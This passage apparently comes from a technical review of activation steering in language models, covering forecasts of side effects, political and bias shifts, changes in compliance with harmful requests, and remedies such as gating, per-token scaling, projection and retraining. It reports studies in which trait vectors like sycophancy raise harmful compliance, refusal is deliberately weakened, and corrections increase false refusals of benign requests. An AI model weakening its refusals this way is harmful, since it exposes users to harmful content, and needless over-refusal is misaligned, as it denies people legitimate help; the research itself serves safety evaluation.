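| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.352 | 0.282 | 71% | 67% |

Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time, so the forecast adds information. It is clearly better than cosine similarity for ranking, but not for signs. On the pairs that both methods covered, the forecast got the sign right only one to four percentage points more often, and the uncertainty intervals for this difference included zero on every model. Cosine similarity is therefore a better guide to signs than the low share of explained variance suggests, although it can't be computed for behaviours that lack a vector.

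Similar vectors also tend to have similar side effects. When Ong and colleagues predicted a vector's side effects by copying those measured for the most similar vector, the ranking correlation rose to between 0.47 and 0.52. This is consistent with the earlier result because the cosine serves a different purpose here. Two vectors that point in nearly the same direction should change the same behaviours, whether or not either one changes the behaviour the other targets. An operator can use this method only with a matrix for the same model that already includes results from steering with a similar vector.

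### What the forecast misses

The forecast is much worse at finding the largest side effects. The 10% of effects it flagged as largest included only 18% to 23% of those that were actually in the largest 10%, about twice the share expected by chance. For the ones it correctly flagged, it predicted the sign correctly at least 90% of the time. An operator can therefore use the forecast to anticipate some large side effects, but it will miss most of them.

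The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is affected than on which steering vector is used. The affected behaviour explained 34% to 49% of the variance in size, compared with 5% to 15% for the vector. For instance, initiative and giving examples were the affected behaviours in six of the nine strongest effects that Ong and colleagues list for Gemma-3-4B. The five behaviours that respond most to other vectors were therefore a better guide to a vector's largest side effects than the forecast's own top five. On average, 42% to 54% of them were among the largest effects, compared with 25% to 34% of the forecast's five. Identifying these behaviours requires measuring side effects once per model, and an operator could then test them first for every new vector.

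The method doesn't predict how many points a score will change either, and it can't order effects of similar size. For the quarter of pairs with the closest measured effects, it picked the larger one 48% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. It does better at comparing whole vectors. The length of Wvᵢ, which needs no probes, ranked the vectors by their total side effects with correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 on the three models. These correlations partly reflect differences in steering strength. After adjustment for strength, they fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the result for Gemma-3-4B was no longer statistically clear.

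Better probes would probably help more than a better W. When Ong and colleagues steered the model and gave the probes the actual change in activations, the forecasts clearly improved in only one of six tests. The probes are trained on ordinary replies, and steered activations can lie outside the range of that training data.

### Bias and political views

The 67 behaviours don't include social bias or political opinions, which other researchers have studied separately. An early experiment, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to bias and ideology, one at a time. These were chosen from millions found by a sparse autoencoder. The paper tested strengths from −20 to 20 on its own scale and looked for side effects between −5 and 5, because knowledge scores held up in that range.

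A feature active in discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% from one end of the steering range to the other, but it raised the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed that share by only 3.9%. The labels describe the texts in which a feature is active, and the experiment showed that they do not reliably predict what steering with the feature does.

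Some side effects were welcome. Steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives at a strength of 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, without reducing accuracy on the same test. But the estimates are noisy because Anthropic sampled only ten answers per question, and all the tests were multiple-choice. The researchers steered the model on the user's question as well as the reply, which may have changed how it processed the question. In a limited comparison, prompting had similar side effects, so features may not be the main reason that opinions on abortion and immigration moved together.

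Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) later tested such effects more systematically in *SteeringSafety*. They used five ways of computing and applying a steering direction on Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They targeted two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, and refusal, which they weakened to test its robustness. After each intervention they ran tests from 18 datasets, covering truthfulness, reasoning, moral judgement, political views and social behaviours such as sycophancy.

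They summarise the side effects as the root mean square of the changes:

E = √((1/n) Σ (score with steering − score without)²)

where n is the number of tests that don't belong to the target. Suppose that steering leaves one score unchanged, raises another by 0.03 and lowers a third by 0.04. The average change is only −0.003, because the rise and the fall nearly cancel, but E is about 0.029. The measure therefore counts changes in both directions, and squaring gives more weight to large ones.

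All five methods had substantial side effects. Scores for social behaviours fell the most, by up to 76%. Weakening refusal often impaired moral judgement, by up to 26%. Depending on the model, steering to reduce hallucinations also shifted political answers by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left. An operator therefore can't use a result from one model to predict even the direction of the change in another.

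These are the worst cases among many combinations. Some tests may overstate the changes, since Siu and colleagues scored several of them by searching the reply for the expected answer. A steered model that phrases its answer differently could lose marks without becoming more biased or less truthful. But the study's default settings already excluded any vector that changed the next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than 0.1 nats on average. That check covers only the first token of the reply.

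The choice of method matters, but no method is best on every measure. Siu and colleagues found that results depended on the combination of method, model and target. In the SteerScope tests, Yang and colleagues found that the ranking of methods varied by side effect, and more so on the smaller of their two models.

### Compliance with harmful requests

A vector for a harmless trait can also change how often a model complies with harmful requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested nine trait vectors, none made to affect refusal, on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers steered each model in both directions along each vector and measured the share of harmful requests that it answered with harmful content.

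Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised the share, and steering towards coordination with other AI systems lowered it. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect. With plain requests the changes were small, averaging between 1.5 and 4.2 percentage points per model across all vectors and strengths. They were much larger when the requests included wording that researchers use to test how robust a model's refusals are. The largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50.

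Steering that lowers the share of harmful replies may also make the model refuse more legitimate requests. On the Qwen models, a vector that reduced harmful compliance sharply increased refusals of benign requests, and one that increased harmful compliance reduced those refusals. A test that uses only harmful requests could therefore make a vector look beneficial when it has just made the model refuse more of everything.

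An ability test is unlikely to reveal any of this. On Qwen 32B, MMLU accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of normal for the three vectors tested, and Li and colleagues conclude that steering left the models' general abilities intact. Their Qwen 7B results do not support this, because steering moved MMLU accuracy from 46.1% to anywhere between 42.9% and 58.4%. On a test of factual recall, each of the four Qwen models had the same accuracy, to one decimal place, under every setting. This is surprising because the vectors changed other answers, and it may mean that steering had no effect in that test.

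### Does overlap with refusal predict the change?

Li and colleagues noticed that the meaning of a trait didn't predict how its vector affected harmful compliance, so they examined the vector's direction. They computed a refusal direction for each model from the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests, and compared each trait vector with it. The more closely a vector pointed along the refusal direction, the more it reduced harmful compliance. With plain requests, the correlation was between −0.78 and −0.96 on all six models. Removing the overlapping part of the vectors weakened the effect, which suggests that the overlap is part of the cause.

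Ong and colleagues found no such relationship. They correlated each vector's overlap with a refusal direction with the vector's measured effect on refusal. They scored refusal rather than compliance, so the correlation would be positive if overlap strengthened refusal. On their three models it was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. The 95% intervals all included zero, and the highest upper limit was 0.19, so the data rule out a strong positive relationship for these vectors. In a smaller test on Gemma-3-4B, the correlation reached 0.24 with one choice of layer, which is far too weak for a useful safety check.

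| | Li and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, including Qwen2.5-7B | Three, including Qwen2.5-7B |
| Vectors per model | 9, for traits such as sycophancy and openness | 46 or 51, for behaviours such as initiative and thoroughness |
| Source of the vectors | Answer letters in multiple-choice questions | Prompts that express or suppress a behaviour |
| Test prompts | Harmful requests | Six sets, one of them with borderline requests |
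| Outcome | Share of replies with harmful content | Strictness of refusal, from 1 to 4 |
| Correlation with overlap | −0.96 to −0.78 for harmful compliance | −0.22 to −0.11 for refusal |

The choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both groups tested Qwen2.5-7B. On that model, Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 with plain requests, which means a strong positive relationship with refusal, while Ong and colleagues found −0.11. However, the two groups steered different layers (19 and 13 of 28, respectively).

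The outcomes differ more. Only 16 of Ong and colleagues' 96 prompts are borderline requests, and some of those are harmless, so most of the replies they averaged are to prompts that give no reason to refuse. Their refusal score also counts heavy caveats, so it may rise when a steered model gives a full, harmful answer to a risky question but adds several warnings. Elaborate replies have more room for warnings, so the elaborate–terse pattern may affect this score more than it affects harmful compliance.

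The vectors may also matter. Li and colleagues' vectors fell into two groups, one pointing along the refusal direction and the other against it. A wide spread makes a relationship easier to see, and with only nine vectors per model, a few extreme ones can produce a high correlation. If most of Ong and colleagues' vectors point only weakly along or against the refusal direction, other influences could easily hide the effect of the overlap. Li and colleagues' own data also include one exception, a correlation of 0.15 on the smallest Qwen model in one of the two kinds of robustness test.

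The two results are therefore compatible. A vector that points strongly along or against the refusal direction may well change how a model handles harmful requests, as Li and colleagues found. But a vector with little overlap can still affect refusals through later layers or through directions the comparison leaves out. Running Ong and colleagues' vectors on Li and colleagues' requests in Qwen2.5-7B, and scoring the replies in both ways, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the vectors and how much from the outcome measured. Without such evidence, a low cosine similarity can't replace testing the steered model on both harmful and harmless requests.

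## Can side effects be reduced without giving up the benefits of steering?

Researchers have removed much of a particular side effect while keeping most of the change they wanted, but each remedy covers only the inputs or behaviours it was built for. Some remedies restrict when steering acts, and others restrict what the operator adds. A few retrain the model, which makes steering harder to undo because the weights are no longer frozen.

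### Steering only some inputs

In 2025 Lee and colleagues introduced conditional activation steering, which applies a steering vector only to prompts that call for it. The operator uses labelled prompts to compute a second direction, called the condition, which represents the kind of input to steer. The program then steers a new prompt only if the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and the condition exceeds a threshold. Suppose the condition is (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold is 0.5. A prompt with the activation (10, 5) has a similarity of 0.89, so the program applies the steering vector. A prompt with the activation (10, −5) has a similarity of 0.18, so the model processes it without steering.

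Jumle built a similar gate for the stored preferences described earlier, but computed each condition from a single remark by the user. The program averages the activations over the user's text so far and rescales them to suppress what all texts have in common, because without the rescaling, unrelated conversations looked almost as similar as related ones. The gate opens if the result matches a stored condition more closely than 95% of the matches on 100 general prompts. The model must process the text twice, once without steering, to decide whether to open the gate, and once with the vector applied.

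To test the gate, Jumle gave the models 50 prompts unrelated to the stored remarks. Every condition used the same random draws, so any difference between two replies had to come from steering. With the gate, 98.4% of replies from the 2B model and 98.2% from the 9B model matched the unsteered replies token for token. Without the gate, 5.7% and 10.1% did.

This is strong evidence for locality of input, at least when the other inputs are clearly unrelated. It is less clear how the gate would handle near misses, such as a question about a jazz musician's biography from a user who dislikes listening to jazz. Even with a low error rate, most openings can be mistakes if few inputs need steering. Jumle's gate opened somewhere on 4.0% of the unrelated prompts with the 9B model. If 10 of 1,000 messages needed steering, a gate with that error rate would also open on about 40 of the other 990, so at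 least four in five openings would be mistakes.

A gate also doesn't reduce side effects on the inputs where it opens. Jumle's tests of broad preferences, such as being vegetarian, used prompts on which the gate was supposed to open. At a steering strength of 2, 61% of the 2B model's replies and 41% of the 9B model's were incoherent, compared with 14% and 3% without steering. Cache entries altered while the gate is open also stay in the conversation, so they can affect later replies even after it closes.

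### Partly open gates

A gate can also open partway. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* computes a value g between 0 and 1 for every token at every steered layer. With an ordinary steering vector, the formula becomes

h + gαv

A small classifier outputs g, an estimate of how much the activation resembles those from unwanted text. To reduce toxic language, for example, the researchers trained the classifier on 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless ones. If it gives one token a g of 0.9 and another a g of 0.02, an α of 2 becomes 1.8 for the first token and 0.04 for the second. The classifier adds only about 8,200 arithmetic operations per token for an activation with 4,096 numbers.

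The researchers compared this method with Contrastive Activation Addition and conditional activation steering. They looked for the lowest toxicity score each method could reach without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3% of its original value. The table shows these scores as percentages.

| Model | Unsteered | Contrastive Activation Addition | The same with a partly open gate | Conditional activation steering |
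|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.1 |

Adding the gate reduced toxicity further on every model within the same limits. Conditional activation steering had little effect on Gemma but also left perplexity and MMLU almost unchanged. On the larger Qwen model, it worked nearly as well as the partly open gate without lowering MMLU accuracy. The researchers compared their own method with others, so an independent comparison would be useful.

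In another experiment, they steered a model away from bananas, as a harmless substitute for toxic content. Given the opening of a fairy tale, the model wrote about computer code with the ungated vector but continued the story with the gated one. On a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, where the gate was open, the gated version avoided bananas, but the quality of the text still suffered, and the model continued with "He lives in the file".

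### Learning the strength from a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, chose the steering strength for each token by studying how prompts change activations. They had a model write a reply with an instruction in its prompt, then processed the same reply again without the instruction. The difference between the two activations at a token shows how strongly the instruction affects that token. With an instruction to be sycophantic, the effect was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas a steering vector with a fixed α is added at the same strength to all of them.

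Their Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) models, two of which appeared earlier as A-PSR and S-PSR, imitate this pattern. They replace the activation h with

h + αλ(h)z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

The direction z, the weights w and the number b all come from training. The operator still sets the overall strength α, but λ scales it for each token. For example, let w = (0.2, −0.1) and b = −1. The activation (10, 5) gives λ = 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the token receives half the usual strength. The activation (4, 3) gives 0.8 − 0.3 − 1 = −0.5, which the formula raises to zero, so that token receives no steering.

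In one version of the training, Heyman and Vandeputte minimised the squared difference between the steered activations and those produced by the prompt. They used only examples in which the prompt had worked and the reply was coherent, so PSR can outperform the prompt it imitates.

They tested the method on three undesirable traits, including sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. The table compares the methods at the average coherence that prompting achieved. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means more of the trait at the same coherence. All four kinds of steering use the same training method.

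| Model | Constant strength, one layer | PSR, one layer | Constant strength, all layers | PSR, all layers | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.4 | 66.8 | 95.8 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 74.7 | 91.3 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.8 | 60.9 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

Ordinary difference-of-means vectors scored only 28.9 to 34.8. Choosing the strength for each token clearly helped in single-layer steering, but steering every layer helped more. With all layers steered, constant strength did about as well as PSR on two of the three models, probably because the model can redistribute the effect among tokens in later layers. The best results therefore came from steering every layer, which gives up locality of site.

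PSR worked less well for formatting instructions, such as writing a reply in two sections, possibly because one direction per layer is not enough to represent them. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting produced the requested format 85.7% of the time and the best PSR model 71.9%. Combining a prompt with single-layer PSR raised this to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. On Mistral 7B, the same combination raised accuracy from 61.8% to 85.5% but lowered coherence from 81.5 to 75.5.

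The method also needs more preparation than a difference of means. Heyman and Vandeputte sampled 1,000 replies per trait from prompts that encouraged the trait, and Yang and colleagues found that A-PSR needed more training examples than DiffMean to approach its full effect. According to the ICML summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, PSR currently replaces single instructions, not full system prompts.

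Coherence is only one side effect, and A-PSR's combined side effects in SteerScope were larger than the custom prompt's. But the steering strength still needs to adapt to each input. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), which also sets the strength by context, notes that even a fixed strength chosen by exhaustive search may be ineffective on new prompts.

### Removing a harmful part of the vector

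An operator can also change the vector itself, rather than when it acts. Luo and colleagues' projection, for example, removes the directions that draw attention away from important tokens. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) uses a similar operation to reduce unintended compliance with harmful requests. Its method, constrained ablation for safe steering, shares the abbreviation CAST with conditional activation steering but works differently.

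The method projects a direction r, of length 1, out of the steering vector v,

v − r(rᵀv)

and rescales the result to the original length of v. With v = (2, 1, 0) and r = (0, 1, 0), the subtraction gives (2, 0, 0). Rescaling gives about (2.24, 0, 0), because v has a length of √5 ≈ 2.24. If the target trait lies along the first axis and the side effect along the second, the new vector has no side effect and slightly more of the trait.

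Finding r is the difficult part. Li and Kasneci start from a random direction and adjust it by gradient descent to restore refusals of harmful requests, subject to two limits. On the target behaviour, the model's output with the corrected vector must differ from its output with the original vector by no more than a set amount. The corrected vector must also not increase refusals of harmless requests. If a candidate direction violates a limit, the procedure gives that limit more weight.

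They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on three models. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models complied with, averaged over the three behaviours and seven test conditions. One condition used plain requests, and the others tested how robust the refusals were. The last column shows how much of the intended change in behaviour remained after the correction, averaged over both steering directions.

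| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed | Effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 105% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 113% |

The learned correction removed nearly all of the increase on Llama and more than all of it on the two Qwen models. On Llama, the highest compliance for any combination of behaviour and test condition fell from 51.2% to 8.3%. The corrected vectors also worked in three test conditions that Li and Kasneci had left out of the training. The rescaling, as in the example above, may partly explain why some vectors kept more than 100% of their effect.

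Removing the known refusal direction did much less. This supports the earlier conclusion that low overlap with that direction doesn't make a vector safe.

False refusals stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the unsteered rate on ordinary instructions. On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the largest increase was 3.2 points, on Llama. These results depended on the limit on false refusals. When Li and Kasneci removed it in a test on Llama, false refusals rose by 13.2 points. Removing both limits raised them by 50.4 points, and the model also lost the target behaviour because it refused most requests.

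The choice of limits also determines how much of the steering effect remains. For the power-seeking vector on the larger Qwen model, the original effect was 1.64 points on a ten-point scale. With the strictest limit on changes to the output, the effect was 1.52 and compliance fell 2.7 points below the unsteered rate. With the loosest limit, compliance fell by 4.0 points, but the effect was only 0.65.

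### A different behaviour is not a restored one

On Qwen2.5-7B, the correction lowered compliance from 35.0% to 15.7%, well below the unsteered 24.5%. The steered model still behaves differently from the original on these requests, which is a side effect even though most operators would welcome it. This can happen because the procedure keeps rewarding stronger refusal after refusal has returned to its original level.

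The result also suggests that the correction does more than remove a component. Averaged over the tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the corrected vectors lowered compliance by about 9 points when added and about 15 when subtracted. Under the first-order account, reversing a weak vector should reverse its side effects. At this strength, the change must therefore depend partly on how later layers respond to larger disturbances, so the toy example with separate axes is too simple.

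The corrected vectors still reduced Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems, which was 81.9% without steering. The original vectors lowered it by 5.6 to 6.8 points, depending on the behaviour, and the corrected vectors lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2 points. Li and Kasneci had set no limit on the loss of mathematical accuracy, so the procedure was not designed to prevent it. An operator could add such a limit, but each added limit leaves fewer ways to keep the intended effect.

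The correction is also specific to one vector. On Qwen2.5-7B, Li and Kasneci averaged the directions learned for the three behaviours and removed the average from a sycophancy vector. The original vector raised compliance by 10.6 points, and the vector with this shared correction raised it by 4.7. A direction learned separately for the sycophancy vector lowered compliance to 5.5 points below the unsteered rate. Each correction uses about 3,600 prompts and takes about 90 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor for the two smaller models, or 120 minutes on a newer one for the larger model. This is much more work than subtracting two averages, but the result is still a single vector that the operator can switch off.

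### Rotating activations

Norm-preserving rotation addresses the growth in activation length that addition can cause. The operator turns the activation towards the target direction and keeps its length the same:

h′ = ‖h‖(cos θ · ĥ + sin θ · u)

Here ĥ is the activation h scaled to length 1, and u is a unit vector perpendicular to it, on the side of the target. The angle θ replaces the steering strength. For h = (50, 0) and u = (0, 1), a rotation by 30 degrees gives (43.3, 25), which still has length 50. Adding 25u instead gives (50, 25), which has length 55.9.

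Rotation may help less than it appears to. The sum (50, 25) has the same direction as h rotated by 26.6 degrees, so after the usual rescaling the next layer would compute the same output from both. Rotation helps only after that, because it keeps the residual stream from getting longer, which would weaken the effect of later layers' outputs. Rotation also turns long and short activations by the same angle, whereas adding a fixed vector turns short ones more.

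Yang and colleagues included a rotation method called Spherical Steering in SteerScope. Their results for other languages on Gemma-2 2B include every method that raised the *AxBench* score by at least 0.1 in English. Spherical Steering is missing, so its English gain was presumably smaller than that. The custom prompt gained 0.84 on the same model in their main comparison. Layer 20 may have been too late for rotation to work well in this model. Rotation also keeps an activation's length constant but can still move it along directions that other behaviours use.

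### Retraining the model

An operator can also keep the steering vector unchanged and train the model to reduce the vector's side effects. Stickland and colleagues proposed a method for this, KL-then-steer, in 2024. They fine-tune the model so that, on harmless prompts, its output with the vector stays close to the original model's output without it. The training minimizes KL divergence, the measure described earlier as a test for side effects. They then steer the fine-tuned model.

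The method only works if the retrained model still responds to the vector on inputs where steering is useful, so training has to teach the model to ignore the vector only on other inputs. This is similar to using a gate, except that the rule is stored in the weights. Using the method alongside an actual gate could reduce the damage when the gate opens by mistake.

However, this training changes the model's weights. Setting α to zero then gives the retrained model, whose unsteered behaviour may differ from the original's, so the operator needs a saved copy of the original weights to get the original model back. The training also prepares the model for particular vectors, so a new vector may require more training.

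Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, offer a way to avoid steering at run time. They are difference-of-means vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. If an operator plans to fine-tune a model on data that might make it more sycophantic, they can add the sycophancy vector during training and remove it afterwards. Because the vector supplies the trait during training, the weights don't have to change to produce it.

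Suppose the model's activations have a component of 2 along the sycophancy direction, and the training data favour 5. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until the component reached 5. If the operator adds a steering vector of size 3 along that direction during training, the total is already 5, so training doesn't push the model to become more sycophantic. When the operator removes the vector, the component returns to 2. If they add 4 instead, training may reduce the model's own contribution to 1, leaving the finished model less sycophantic than it was at the start.

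The finished model runs without a vector, so it avoids the losses that steering can cause while a model generates text. However, the operator can no longer change the strength for each request. Changing the strength used in training requires retraining the model, and reversing the result requires reloading the earlier weights. This approach therefore suits operators who already planned to fine-tune the model more than those who chose steering to avoid fine-tuning.

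### A test procedure for one vector

The procedure below combines the methods described so far, and the numbers in its example are invented. Suppose a company wants its tutoring assistant to give shorter replies and has computed a steering vector for brevity.

**1. Choosing protected behaviours and setting limits.** Before trying any steering strengths, the company lists the behaviours that should stay the same. The list should include mathematics, because students depend on it. It should also include refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and behaviours that respond to many vectors, such as giving examples. If students write in several languages, the company needs tests in each.

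| Protected behaviour | Limit compared with the unsteered model |
|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy | Falls by no more than 3 points |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Rises by no more than 2 points |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Rises by no more than 2 points |
| Giving examples, scored from 1 to 4 | Moves by no more than 0.2 in either direction |

The tests must be large enough to detect such changes. If steering changes whether the answer is correct on a share p of n questions, and about as many answers improve as get worse, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy extends about

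1.96 × √(p/n)

on either side. With p = 4%, this is 1.0 point for 1,500 questions and 4.9 points for 64. A test with 64 questions therefore can't establish that a loss is below 3 points.

**2. Choosing and fixing a setting.** The company tries different layers and strengths on one set of prompts and runs the matched-divergence control described earlier. It then fixes the layer, strength, steered tokens and any gate threshold. If it later changes any of these, the earlier results no longer apply.

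**3. Test on new inputs.** The company measures reply length and all the protected behaviours on prompts it didn't use to build the vector or choose the setting. It counts the replies that became longer as well as measuring the average change. If there is a gate, it also tests prompts that closely resemble the intended ones but shouldn't trigger the gate. The company then tests a simple instruction to be brief. If the instruction shortens replies as much with smaller side effects, there is little reason to use the vector. If the vector breaks a limit and the company adjusts the setting, it needs to test again on another set of new prompts.

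**4. Remove the vector and start a new conversation.** The company sets α to zero and compares next-token probabilities on fixed texts with those it recorded before steering. The probabilities should differ no more than they do between two unsteered runs. The company should run the test just after steered requests with the same system prompt, and with its usual caching on, because a larger difference could then show that the service is reusing cache entries from steered requests.

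**5. Remove the vector in the same conversation.** After ten steered replies, the company sets α to zero and asks the next question. To find out what remains of the steering, it repeats the question under different conditions and compares the results with those from an unsteered conversation. Each figure is an average over many conversations.

| Condition for the next reply | Average length in tokens |
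|---|---|
| Conversation never steered | 180 |
| Vector removed, text and cache kept | 120 |
| Vector removed, text kept, cache recomputed | 135 |
| Steered replies replaced with unsteered ones, cache recomputed | 180 |

In this example, removing the vector leaves the next reply 60 tokens shorter than normal. Recomputing the cache restores 15 of those tokens, so the other 45 are missing because the model continues in the style of its earlier replies. The company should also repeat the protected tests under these conditions, because reply length could return to normal while another behaviour stays altered.
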